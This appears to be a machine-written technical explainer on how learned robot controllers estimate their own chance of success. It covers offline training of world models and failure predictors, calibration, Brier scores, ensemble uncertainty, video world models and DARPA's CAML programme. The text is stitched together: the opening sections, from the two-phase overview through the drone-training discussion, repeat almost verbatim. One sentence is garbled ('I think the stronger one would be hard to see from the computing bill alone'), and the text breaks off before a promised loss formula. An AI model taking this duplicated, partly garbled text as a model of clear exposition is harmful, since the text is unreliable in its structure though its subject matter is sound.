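# Offline training and online competency assessment for learned robot controllers

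## What are the two phases, and why are they kept apart?

Many robots run on controllers that engineers trained from data instead of writing by hand. Such a controller, called a policy, maps what the robot observes to what it does next. No training covers everything a robot may meet. *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration* (Chernova, 2009) explains that most real settings have far too many possible states for a teacher to show the right action in each one, so the training samples some of them and the policy generalises to the rest. The policy sometimes generalises badly and chooses a poor action in a state the training didn't cover.

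One response is to have the robot estimate its own chance of success. In the offline phase, before the robot starts work, developers train the policy, build models that predict when it will succeed, and do the testing and calibration. In the online phase, the robot uses the finished models as it works to judge whether it can do the current task, and calls a person if its chances look poor.

The robot estimates its competency, which is how likely it is to achieve a stated outcome in a given task, state and environment. Competency depends on which outcome is stated. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a simulated truck that delivers doughnuts through a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. An evaluator could hold the truck to a delivery time or to a maximum number of police complaints, and the same truck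 may meet one standard and miss the other. Its competency would hardly change if it carried bread instead of doughnuts, but may change a lot if a strict speed limit were added after the design was finished.

### One delivery, from training to handover

A hospital robot, for example, might carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards using a learned navigation policy, a laser scanner and a camera. A remote operator looks after several such robots from a desk and can drive any of them by hand. The stated outcome is that the robot reaches the right ward within ten minutes without touching anybody.

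In the offline phase, the developers train the policy and then let it drive the robot thousands of times, mostly in a simulator and sometimes in a closed corridor with foam obstacles. Each run from start to end is called a rollout, and the developers record whether the robot arrived. They use the logs to train two models. The world model predicts the states that follow from a starting state and a sequence of actions. The failure predictor estimates how likely the policy is to fail during a run, without simulating the future.

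The developers then calibrate the predictions by comparing them with results from runs they kept out of the training. About 80% of the runs with a predicted success rate of 80% should succeed. If only 65% do, the developers correct the scores or move the threshold at which the robot has to ask for help. At the end, the robot's disk holds the policy, the two models, a compressed record of the training conditions, and the thresholds.

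The online phase begins when an order comes in for ward 6. The robot reads its position, its battery level and the map, starts the world model from that state, and runs the policy inside the model 200 times. If 184 of the simulated runs reach the ward in time, the estimated chance of arriving in time is 92%. This is above the 85% threshold, so the robot sets off.

Halfway there, the robot reaches a wet floor and a row of folded beds along one wall. The floor scatters the laser beam, and the failure predictor's score rises above its threshold. The robot stops, which is its fallback behaviour, the action it takes by itself to stay safe until somebody acts. It sends the operator a request and a camera picture. The operator takes the controls, steers past the beds and gives control back, a transfer called the handover.

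If the policy would have passed the beds unaided, the request was a false alarm. If the robot had driven into them without making a request, the run would have counted as a missed failure. If the training data contained no wet floors, the robot is facing a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the offline data and those in operation.

### Why the policy's output is not enough

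We cannot read the robot's chances of success from the policy itself, because its output at any moment is an action, such as a slight left turn at walking speed. That command contains no information about the ward, the ten minutes or the beds around the corner.

Many policies attach a number to the action. A policy that works as a classifier, for example, chooses among a few possible actions and gives each one a confidence score. The score reflects how clearly the training examples favour one action in similar states. If the examples consistently showed the wrong action, that action will score high even though it makes the robot hit the wall.

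Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and reward, offers a better candidate in its value function, V(s), which is the total reward that the policy can expect to collect from state s onwards. But Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, point out that developers tune reward functions heavily to get the behaviour they want, and that rescaling the rewards can drastically change what a confidence measure built on them means. Their own simulated drone earned 10 points for each target it reached and lost only 0.01 for hitting the ground, so a flight that reached two targets and then crashed would score far higher than one that reached a single target and stayed in the air. An operator who wants the aircraft back learns little from the total reward. The group therefore reports on outcomes that a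 person can name, such as the number of targets visited or the battery left at the end.

### Why the costly work comes first

The same drone study shows how much data training can require. Conlon and colleagues trained their world model on 40,000 simulated flights of one minute each, or nearly four weeks of flying time. They generated the flights by sending random commands to the control surfaces and the engine, which nobody would do with a real aircraft. In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) explain that random commands are useful because they explore the environment thoroughly and keep the world model independent of any one task, so developers can later run any policy inside it. Crashes in a simulator do no damage, and they provide some of the most informative data.

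Testing is the other reason, and I think the stronger one would be hard to see from the computing bill alone.

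## What are the two phases, and why are they kept apart?

Many robots run on controllers that engineers trained from data instead of writing by hand. Such a controller, called a policy, maps what the robot observes to what it does next. No training covers everything a robot may meet. Chernova (2009) explains in *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration* that most real settings have far too many possible states for a teacher to show the right action in each one. The training therefore samples some states, and the policy generalises to the rest, sometimes badly.

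One response is to have the robot estimate its own chances of success. In the offline phase, before the robot starts work, developers train the policy, build models of when it succeeds, and do all the testing and calibration. In the online phase, the working robot uses the finished models to judge whether it can do its current job, and calls a person if its chances look poor.

The robot estimates its competency, which is how likely it is to achieve a stated outcome in a given task, state and environment. Competency therefore depends on the outcome chosen. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a simulated truck that delivers doughnuts through a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. An evaluator could hold the truck to a delivery time or to a maximum number of police complaints, and the truck may meet one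 standard but miss the other. Replacing the doughnuts with bread barely changes the truck's competency, but adding a strict speed limit that the designers never planned for may change it a lot.

### One delivery, from training to handover

For example, a hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. It has a learned navigation policy, a laser scanner and a camera. A remote operator looks after several such robots and can drive any of them manually. The stated outcome is that the robot reaches the right ward within ten minutes without touching anybody.

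In the offline phase, the developers train the policy and then collect thousands of rollouts, which are runs of the policy from start to end. Most rollouts take place in a simulator and some in a closed corridor with foam obstacles, and the developers record whether the robot arrived each time. They use these logs to train two models. The world model predicts the states that follow from a starting state and a sequence of actions. The failure predictor estimates, during a run, how likely the policy is to fail, without simulating the future.

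Next, the developers calibrate the predicted success rates on runs that they kept out of the training. Of the runs with a predicted success rate of 80%, about 80% should have succeeded. If only 65% did, the developers correct the scores or move the threshold at which the robot has to ask for help. At the end, the robot's disk holds the policy, the two models, a compressed record of the training conditions, and the thresholds.

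The online phase begins when an order comes in for ward 6. The robot reads its position, its battery level and the map, starts the world model from that state, and runs the policy inside the model 200 times. Suppose 184 of the runs reach the ward in time. The estimated chance of success is then 184/200, or 92%, which is above the 85% threshold, so the robot sets off.

Halfway there, the robot reaches a wet floor and a row of folded beds along one wall. The floor scatters the laser beam, and the failure predictor's score rises above its threshold. The robot stops, which is its fallback behaviour: what it does by itself to stay safe until somebody acts. It sends the operator a request and a camera picture. The operator takes the controls, steers past the beds and gives control back, a transfer called the handover.

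If the policy would have passed the beds without help, the request was a false alarm. If the robot had driven into them without asking, the run would count as a missed failure. If the training data contained no wet floors, there is a distribution shift, which means the operating conditions differ from those in the offline data.

### Why the policy's output is not enough

The robot's chances of success can't be determined from the policy's output alone. At any moment that output is an action, such as a slight left turn at walking speed, which includes nothing about the ward, the ten minutes or the beds around the corner.

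Many policies output a number along with the action. For example, a classifier policy, which chooses among a few possible actions, gives each one a confidence score. The score reflects how clearly the training examples favour one action in states like the current one. If the examples consistently show the wrong action, that action's score will be high even though it drives the robot into the wall.

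Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and reward, offers a better candidate. Its value function, V(s), is the total reward that the policy can expect to collect from state s onwards. However, *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers tune reward functions heavily to get the behaviour they want, and that rescaling the rewards can drastically change the meaning of a confidence measure built on them. In the paper's simulations, a drone earned 10 points for each target it reached and lost only 0.01 for hitting the ground. A flight that reached two targets and then crashed would therefore score far higher than one that reached a single target and stayed in the air, so an operator learns little from the total about whether the aircraft will come back. For this reason, the group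 reports on outcomes that a person can name, such as the number of targets visited or the battery left at the end.

### Why the costly work comes first

In the drone study, Conlon and colleagues trained their world model on 40,000 simulated one-minute flights, or nearly four weeks of flying. They generated the flights by sending random commands to the control surfaces and the engine, which nobody would do with a real aircraft. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) explains that random commands explore the environment thoroughly and keep the world model independent of any one task, so developers can later run any policy inside it. The training data also needs to include some crashes, which harm nobody in a simulator.

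Errors are also hard to measure during operation. When the operator steers the hospital robot past the beds, the developers can't tell from the log whether the policy would have failed or the alarm was false. Offline, they can let the run continue and see whether the policy fails.

Testing is also a reason to stop the learning once the robot is deployed. Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, describe freezing the finished policy as standard procedure for the vast majority of learning algorithms. A frozen policy no longer improves on the job, but its test results still apply to it. A success rate from held-out runs describes only the policy that produced those runs, so if the policy kept changing in the hospital, a safety case (the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its use) would rest on evidence about a different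 controller.

Developers working offline cannot observe the corridor on the evening of the task. Israelsen and colleagues divide everything that affects a task into factors that the designers considered and factors that they did not. The designers of the doughnut truck may have assumed that its processor stays cool and that the roadside sensors locate the gang accurately. On a hot day or a bumpy road, either assumption can fail, and the chance of competent performance then often drops drastically. Only the online phase has current sensor readings, and even these go out of date. Acharya and colleagues start their forecasts from a single real observation and take every later state from the model. This is one reason to repeat the assessment during the task, as Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, do in a simulated delivery when observations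 differ from the model's predictions.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain, or about to fail

A robot's "confidence" can refer to any of three things: whether the input resembles the training data, whether the policy is certain about which action to take, or whether the task will succeed. People probably confuse them because they often coincide.

Chernova and Veloso built separate tests for the first two. In their method, Confidence-Based Autonomy, a robot learns from a human teacher while it practises. Before each action, the algorithm computes the distance from the current state to the nearest state the teacher has demonstrated, and the classifier's confidence in its chosen action. The robot acts alone only if the distance is below one threshold and the confidence is above another. Otherwise it pauses and asks the teacher what to do. The distance threshold is three times the average distance between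 neighbouring demonstrations. The confidence threshold is the classifier's average confidence on held-out examples that it got wrong, calculated separately for each decision boundary.

A single test would not be enough, because a policy can be certain about an unfamiliar input. For example, when the training data form a ring, many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle, which contains no demonstrations.

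The opposite case arises when a trolley stands in the middle of the hospital corridor. The input is familiar because the robot's training data contains hundreds of trolleys, but the demonstrators passed them on the left about as often as on the right. The policy is therefore highly uncertain about which way to go, even though the delivery will succeed either way. A robot that asks for help whenever its policy is uncertain will interrupt the operator at every trolley. Chernova and Veloso describe this situation, with an obstacle and free space on both sides, and extended their method so that the policy represents "left or right" as a legitimate choice.

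A controller can also fail without either test giving a warning. Chernova and Veloso tried their method in a highway simulator, where the learner's car drove at a fixed 60 mph among slower traffic and could only keep its lane or shift left or right. In the version that relied on the car's requests for demonstrations, with a separate threshold for each decision boundary, the requests stopped after 504 demonstrations. In a test of 1,000 time steps, the car was then in contact with another vehicle in 1.9% of them, typically because it had merged too close. The teacher's own collision rate was zero. The car stopped colliding only when the teacher could also watch it and correct its mistakes afterwards, which brought the total to 703 demonstrations. A person answered these requests, but the conditions were favorable because the teacher was one of the two researchers and the simulator paused while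 the car waited.

Some failures aren't caused by the robot's choice of action. If the night staff have locked the door to ward 6, the robot can follow a familiar route and steer correctly but still fail to deliver the medicines. World models and failure predictors are designed to predict success directly. A test for unfamiliar input is still useful alongside them, mainly to warn that their predictions may be unreliable.

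### Where the idea came from

Confidence-Based Autonomy was a learning method that used requests to collect training data. Chernova's thesis extended it to one teacher with up to seven robots. Near the end of their article, Chernova and Veloso suggest leaving the request mechanism on after learning ends, so that it can alert the user to system errors and unexpected input with negligible computation. This use, which they left for further studies, is close to the online phase described above.

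A second line of work, on machine self-confidence, developed around the University of Colorado Boulder. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues trace it to papers from 2015 onwards and define machine self-confidence as an agent's perception of how competent it is to carry out tasks within desired parameters, given its uncertainties and limited reasoning ability. The Colorado framework splits this into five factors: the expected outcome, the quality of the planning algorithm, the quality of the model, the match with the user's intent, and past experience. Israelsen and colleagues show how to compute the first two and treat the other three as open problems. In an earlier user study from the same line of work, self-confidence reports helped supervisors decide which tasks to assign to a simulated delivery vehicle and which to refuse, but the supervisors never had to take over the driving. *A Survey of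 Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) reviews the methods and still calls self-assessment an emerging field.

The largest organised effort came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme in January 2019. DARPA wanted learning systems that continuously assess their own performance and report it in a form people can use. Its *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) gives the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car can tell a person from an object with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other is 99% accurate but has made fewer than 100 attempts. The rider has to weigh higher accuracy against fewer attempts, and could not do so from a single confidence figure.

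DARPA planned three years of research and one year of demonstrations, in four technical areas. DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)* describes the first area as a memory of the conditions a system has met, and the second as a summary of its behaviour in general rules, such as driving slowly on dirt roads. The third combined the two into statements of competency, and the fourth was demonstrations on military platforms. Contracts worth $20.9 million went to SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. The solicitation, which Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program* reproduces, limited the evaluation to the accuracy of the machine's statements. It left out how people perceive those statements, so the evaluation did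 not cover whether an operator would act well on a correct one.

BAE's product, MindfuL, follows the two-phase pattern closely. Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* (2020) describes how it works. During training, the software groups features of the environment into topics such as "dark" or "rain" and stores how well the learning system performed under each. In live use, it needs access only to the same sensor data, not to the learning system. It compares the present scene with the stored ones, alerts the operator if the difference is statistically significant, predicts a competency score from past performance, and may recommend a manual override. In 2020 BAE was testing it mainly on image classification and object identification, and hoped to use it for ground-vehicle navigation. DARPA's page *CAML* now lists the programme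 as complete.

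## How does offline training produce a model that forecasts the robot's own success?

BAE's MindfuL predicts competency from past performance under similar conditions. This is less reliable when a task combines conditions in a new way, such as a long route with a half-empty battery and a crowded lift. A robot with a world model can instead simulate the new task and count how often it succeeds.

### From one observation to a percentage

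Developers first collect trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on), and then train the world model on them. When a task arrives, the policy chooses an action for the robot's current state, and the model draws a next state at random from the distribution it predicts. The policy then chooses an action for that simulated state, and the loop continues until the task ends or time runs out. The hospital robot ran this simulation 200 times from one starting state and reported the fraction of runs with each outcome as its competency.

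The model must sample each next state at random, because if it always returned the most likely one, every run would be the same and its forecast of success could only be 0% or 100%.

The number of runs limits the forecast's precision. With 200 runs, the hospital robot's forecast of 92% has a margin of about four percentage points either way, and halving that margin takes four times as many runs. The margin reflects only sampling chance, so it would be just as narrow if the model had learned the wrong speed for the lift.

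One batch of runs can be enough to estimate the probabilities of several outcomes, because each run is a complete trajectory. For a simulated arm that pushes a ball, Acharya and colleagues used forecasts from a single starting position to estimate, for example, an 83% chance that the ball reaches its target within 15 seconds and a 4% chance that it goes faster than 0.8 m/s.

### The recurrent variational autoencoder

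Their world model, a recurrent variational autoencoder (VAE), learns the probability of a whole sequence of states, given the first state and the actions:

p(s₁, s₂, s₃, … | s₀; a₀, a₁, a₂, …)

The model computes the probability of a sequence of states one step at a time, multiplying the probability of s₁ given s₀ and a₀ by the probability of s₂ given everything before it, and so on.

At each step, the model also draws a latent variable zₜ, a set of random numbers that represents influences missing from the recorded state. A network called the decoder combines zₜ with the current state, the action and a memory of earlier steps to predict the next state. Different draws give different predictions, which can form separate clusters. If the ball can roll off either side of the arm, the model can predict both outcomes, whereas a single bell curve would peak between them.

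During training, a second network, the encoder, estimates which values of zₜ fit the recorded trajectory. Training minimises a loss with two terms, summed over the time steps:

loss = Σₜ { −E[log p(sₜ₊₁ | s₀…sₜ; a₀…aₜ; zₜ)] + β · KL[q(zₜ | s₀…sₜ; a₀…aₜ) ‖ p(zₜ)] }

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is large when the decoder gives a low probability to the state that came next. E is the average over the encoder's values of zₜ. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a distribution p(zₜ) that the developers chose in advance. This difference matters because the developers discard the encoder after training and draw zₜ from p(zₜ) for every forecast. The weight β balances the two terms. If either dominates, the model can stop using zₜ, so Acharya and colleagues raised β gradually from 0 to more than 1.

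The training data came from random actions, but the tests required purposeful ones, which a planner chose instead of a trained policy network. At each step, the planner tried many action sequences in a separate deterministic model and took the first action of the best sequence. The published scores therefore apply to the planner.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The group measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

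Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fₙ − oₙ)²

Here fₙ is the forecast probability of success, and oₙ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose a robot forecasts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 for three deliveries, and only the first two succeed. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, so the score is 0.14/3, or about 0.047. If the third delivery had succeeded, its squared error would have been 0.49 and the score 0.18. A lower score is better, and a robot that always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25.

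The experiments used two simulated tasks. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright for a whole episode. In Pusher, a two-jointed arm has to push a ball to a target. Some versions added random noise to the actions, and one version of Pusher varied the arm's strength between 50% and 100% without including it in the recorded state. The comparison models were a probabilistic network without memory, which draws each next state from a bell curve, and a deterministic network with memory. Each was tested on 1,000 forecasts per task.

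| Brier score | Recurrent VAE | Probabilistic, no memory | Deterministic, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, average | 0.145 | 0.218 | 0.312 |
| CartPole, noisy | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher, average | 0.088 | 0.199 | 0.162 |
| Pusher, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, noisy | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

The deterministic network forecasts only 0 or 1, so its Brier score equals the share of forecasts it gets wrong, which was 16% on Pusher and nearly half on noisy CartPole. On noisy CartPole, both comparison models did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The recurrent VAE had the best score in every version. Its predicted probabilities on Pusher also came closest to the observed success rates, though they didn't match perfectly.

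These results cover only the forecasting step. No operator acted on a forecast, and the simulators were far simpler than a hospital. A forecast made from one starting observation also misses anything that appears later, such as a trolley rolling into the corridor.

### Randomness and missing knowledge

Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their model captured only aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains however much data the developers collect. Its sources include sensor noise, wheel slip and the effects of unmeasured variables. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself, whose weights may be wrong because the training data were scarce or unlike the present situation. More training data can reduce it. A single world model will still output a percentage in a situation absent from its training data, without indicating that the number is a guess.

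An ensemble helps to reveal such guesses. Developers train several models on the same task, typically starting each from different random weights. The models fit the training data about equally well, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, trained an ensemble of recurrent VAEs and separated the two kinds of uncertainty using entropy, H, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is:

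aleatoric = average of H(each model's forecast)

epistemic = H(combined forecast) − average of H(each model's forecast)

They applied this to the predicted states, but the arithmetic is easier to follow for a plain success or failure. Suppose five models put the hospital robot's chance of success at 0.9, 0.9, 0.85, 0.2 and 0.15. The mean is 0.6, so the combined forecast has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The models' own entropies average only 0.58 bits, and the difference of about 0.4 bits is the epistemic uncertainty. If all five models had given 0.6, the combined forecast and each model's own forecast would have an entropy of 0.97 bits, so the epistemic uncertainty would be zero.

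When the models all predict 0.6, about four deliveries in ten should fail, and more training data will not change that. The operator can decide whether the odds are acceptable, or make the task easier by allowing more time. When the models' predictions differ widely, some of them must be badly wrong, and the 60% is not a usable estimate. The robot should treat its competency as unknown and ask for help, and the developers should collect data from similar situations.

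In the ensemble study, Acharya and colleagues gave the Pusher arm 30 seconds to get the ball to its target. The forecast success rate was 99.6% without noise and 75.2% with noisy actions, where aleatoric uncertainty was highest. For starting states outside the training range, epistemic uncertainty rose from 0.376 to 0.690 bits, the highest of the three conditions, yet the forecast was still 84.3%. An operator who saw only the percentages would trust the unfamiliar case more than the noisy one. Acharya and colleagues did not compare these forecasts with actual success rates, and they describe the results as preliminary. An ensemble can also miss a problem altogether, because models trained on the same data may agree on the same wrong answer.

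### How small errors grow

Each simulated state is the input for the next prediction, so errors carry over. Suppose the hospital robot's world model makes ten predictions a second, and each adds an error of 1 mm to the robot's position along the corridor. A ten-minute delivery takes 6,000 predictions. If the errors are forwards as often as backwards, they largely cancel, and the final position is typically about 8 cm off. If they are all forwards, it is 6 m off, and the simulated robot may enter the wrong ward. The policy can't correct the mistake, because it receives only the simulated position. The error can also grow faster once the simulated states no longer resemble the training data.

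*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this drift in models that predict camera images. Over 40 seconds, general-purpose video models often began plausibly, but then the viewpoint shifted and objects lost their identity. Adding a memory that permanently kept the first frame improved the predictions over the whole 40 seconds. Another remedy is to simulate shorter stretches. *WoVR* (2026), which trains policies inside a world model, reports that long simulated runs can end in a success that would not have happened in reality, so it starts some runs close to the critical moments. A robot forecasting a delivery from the pharmacy door has to simulate the whole route, but if it repeats the forecast halfway there, the simulation has less distance over which to drift.

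### Forecasts from video

A state consists of 4 numbers in CartPole and 12 in Pusher. A policy that works from cameras needs images, so its world model usually has to generate video. In the studies that follow, researchers evaluated policies offline by running them in both a video model and a reference environment, either a real robot or a conventional simulator, and comparing the success rates. No robot used its forecast to decide whether to start a task, and no operator took over.

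In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show as the arms moved through a sequence of poses. The team tested eight policies on five tasks and compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. The team then changed the background, added toys as distractions or replaced the object to be moved. For the best policy, predicted and real success across these changes had a correlation of 0.86, though the predictions were again too low. Each run lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the video.

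A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, but the predicted success rates need not equal the actual ones. If three policies succeed 50%, 70% and 90% of the time and a model predicts 20%, 40% and 60%, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is 30 percentage points too low. Developers could still use that model to choose the best policy, but a robot that leaves the pharmacy only when the forecast is at least 85% would never leave, even with the policy that succeeds 90% of the time.

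The size of the error therefore matters more for competency. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares its world model with LIBERO, a simulator for tabletop tasks, on eight policies whose success rates ranged from 29% to 85%. The world model's success rates differed from LIBERO's by 2.8 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. A second world model reached a correlation of 0.91 but underestimated the success rates of the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. On real robots, *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 across 12 combinations of policy and task, but its fitted line would forecast about 19% for a policy with a real success rate of 10%, and about 84% for one with a real rate of 90%. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) recommends reporting the calibration of success probabilities as well as correlations and rankings.

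The real success rates are uncertain too. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) bases its comparison on five real runs for each task and policy, so a single run can shift the real average by up to 20 points.

Video adds another source of error, because a person or program has to judge whether each generated clip shows a success. The Gemini team relied on human judges. A robot assessing itself would need an automatic judge, and the one Ma and colleagues trained gave the same score as human annotators on 88% of videos.

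### Why video models miss failures

A forecast of success that is too low causes false alarms, and one that is too high can cause a missed failure. Random actions produce many failures, but video models for robots learn largely from successful demonstrations, as Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, so their forecasts are more likely to be too high. If the data never show a gripper opening too early, the model may predict that a cup will reach the shelf even when the gripper releases it too soon.

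*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The researchers altered successful action sequences, for example by releasing an object too soon, and ran them in a simulator to see which ones failed. A world model trained on the standard data scored about 80% of 484 such failures as successes, meaning on the success side of the midpoint. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.495, no better than chance. After the researchers added executed failures and successes to the training data, the model scored only 30% of the failures as successes, and the AUROC rose to 0.743. Three further training runs did worse, and the average share of failures scored as successes over all four runs was 38%. On a real robot arm, the researchers measured whether the predicted images looked more like a success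 or a failure. The share of failures that looked like successes fell from 90% to 33%.

This improvement came with a rise in the share of successful runs that the model scored as failures, from 31% to 38%. Xu and colleagues also show that a low rate of false optimism can be misleading. On a set of longer tasks, the retrained model scored only 2.5% of failures as successes, but scored 99% of successes as failures.

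Other models vary widely in how often they wrongly show success. *MiraBench* (2026) tested three models with changes that should cause failure, and they showed success in 60%, 38% and 0% of cases, with about 30 videos per model. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline model showed completed grasps where the real grasp had failed. Further training on altered actions reduced the average error in the success rate, measured against a simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

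The hardest test of a competency forecast is whether it tracks changes in the scene. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for small changes in position, orientation or size that lowered a policy's success rate by at least 30 points in simulation, and ran the same policy under both conditions in seven world models. In 95% of the comparisons, the predicted change was smaller than the change in the simulator. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success from 100% to 0%, but four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points. The researchers chose steep drops, which makes underestimates more likely, but repeated runs in the simulator reproduced the drops almost exactly.

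The same study compared success rates across five policies within each task, which is a stricter test than averaging over many tasks, as *PrimeSim* does. The best world model reached a correlation of 0.597, while a second set of runs in the simulator reached 0.942. The evidence that world models can rank policies by average success is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can make the prediction the robot needs, which is whether a particular policy will succeed with a particular bottle at a particular angle.

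A world model can also be useful without simulating the task to its end. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) passes the world model's internal prediction for the next few actions to a failure predictor. The predictor's AUROC on real runs was between 0.79 and 0.93 across four combinations of robot arm and policy. Its score ranks runs by risk but does not give a probability of success. The world model is also slow and needs a lot of computation, which makes it difficult to run on the robot itself.

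## How can a robot be trained to recognise that it is about to fail?

Foresight still has to run a world model alongside the policy. Most failure predictors don't use one, and instead compute their score from what is available at each moment, such as the camera image, the policy's internal activity and the actions it has chosen. This takes little computation. The predictor in *SAFE* (2025) needs less than a millisecond per decision, under 1% of the time the policies it monitors take to choose an action.

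The score measures only how closely a run resembles earlier runs, not how it would end, so it depends heavily on which runs the developers recorded. Failed runs are the most informative, but they are also the hardest to collect because they can break the robot or whatever is near it.

### Predicting from the conditions

BAE's MindfuL relies on a record of past performance under different conditions. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes how the company built such a record for a simulated self-driving car. The learned part was a neural network that estimated the distance to obstacles from a camera image, and any obstacle within 8 metres required a manoeuvre. The team generated 80,000 simulated images, in conditions that included rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. It then measured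 the network's performance and fitted a topic model, a statistical method that finds features that tend to occur together. The topic model describes each image as a mixture of conditions, and further models use that mixture to predict the network's error and its "strategy".

A strategy here is a group of similar activation patterns inside the network. Suppose that during training, dark scenes nearly always produced patterns from strategy 1, and only sunny scenes produced patterns from strategy 8. If a dark scene now produces a pattern from strategy 8, the network is probably processing the image incorrectly. The system can detect this mismatch without knowing the true distance to anything.

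Planer and Sierchio report that the system identified more than 95% of the conditions that affected competency and predicted the right strategy in 90% of trials. Its performance estimates scored 99% on a measure based on the Brier score, and 80% when the system used only a coarse summary of the conditions. These are the company's own figures, and the team measured competency on the training images, where a network usually makes fewer errors than on new ones. The system also suggests an alternative when the network is likely to fail, but no operator acted on a suggestion in the evaluation.

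This design needs the true distances for every image. A simulator provides them automatically, but a real car would need a second, more accurate sensor to measure them.

Designers may already know many of the conditions that matter. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, start from a list of the assumptions in the robot's software, for example that the camera image has little noise and that the robot moves straight when commanded to. For nearly every assumption, the designers write a small program, called an alignment checker, that tests during the run whether the assumption holds. Progress checkers add general measures, such as the robot's average speed so far. The robot then predicts how long the task will take:

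predicted total time = t + C · η

Here t is the time already spent, and C is the planner's estimate of the remaining time if every assumption holds. The factor η is how many times longer the rest of the task took in similar past situations than the planner had estimated. The robot finds η by looking up the past moments when the checkers' readings were most similar to the current ones.

Suppose the hospital robot is three minutes into a delivery and the planner estimates four more. The robot finds ten similar moments in its records. In eight of them η was 1.5, which gives a total of nine minutes, and in the other two it was 2, which gives eleven. If all ten count equally, the chance of meeting the ten-minute limit is 80%, though the published method gives closer matches more weight.

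The group at Brigham Young University tested this on two simulated robots and on a real Sawyer arm, which had five minutes to arrange nine blocks on a table. Training for the arm took only 30 runs, 20 of them with altered camera settings, and testing used another 30. Halfway through the allotted time, the predictions separated successes from failures well on all three robots. On the arm and one of the simulated robots, the alignment checkers separated them well much earlier, before slow progress could have revealed a problem.

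The robot could be slow to predict failure after a sudden change. When the researchers damaged a simulated robot's wheel more severely than in any training run, the checkers detected the violation, but the robot kept predicting success for a long time because its records contained no comparable failure. In another test, a person moved each block away just as the arm reached for it. The checker for moving objects did not work as intended, so the robot still predicted success when it relied on the alignment checkers alone. The progress checkers lowered the predicted chance of success within 30 to 40 seconds.

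Writing the checkers also takes a lot of work. For one simulated robot, the self-assessment took more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the software that controlled the robot. All three robots ran hand-designed planners, so their designers could list the assumptions, but a learned policy depends on regularities in its training data that nobody wrote down. Checks on the camera, motors and progress would still apply to it, but they would miss many of the reasons it fails.

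### Learning from failed runs

With a learned policy, developers can instead record what happens inside the policy when it fails. *SAFE* does this for vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies that take camera images and a written instruction and can attempt many different tasks. VLAs succeed in as many as 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at new ones. Developers cannot record failures for every new task in advance, so the failure predictor has to work on tasks it was not trained on.

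The predictor takes as input the numbers in the VLA's final layer, just before the model converts them into an action. In a plot of these numbers for ten simulated tasks, failing runs from different tasks fell in the same region. In one run, the numbers moved into this region only after the robot dropped a pot.

Each training run has a single label, success or failure, so nobody has to mark the moment when a run went wrong. The label "failure" also covers the good steps before the mistake. Training can still work because those steps resemble steps from successful runs, and appearing under both labels moves their scores towards the middle. The steps after a mistake appear almost only in failed runs, so their scores rise.

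One version of the predictor is a small recurrent network with a memory of earlier steps. Training minimises this loss, summed over all steps of all runs:

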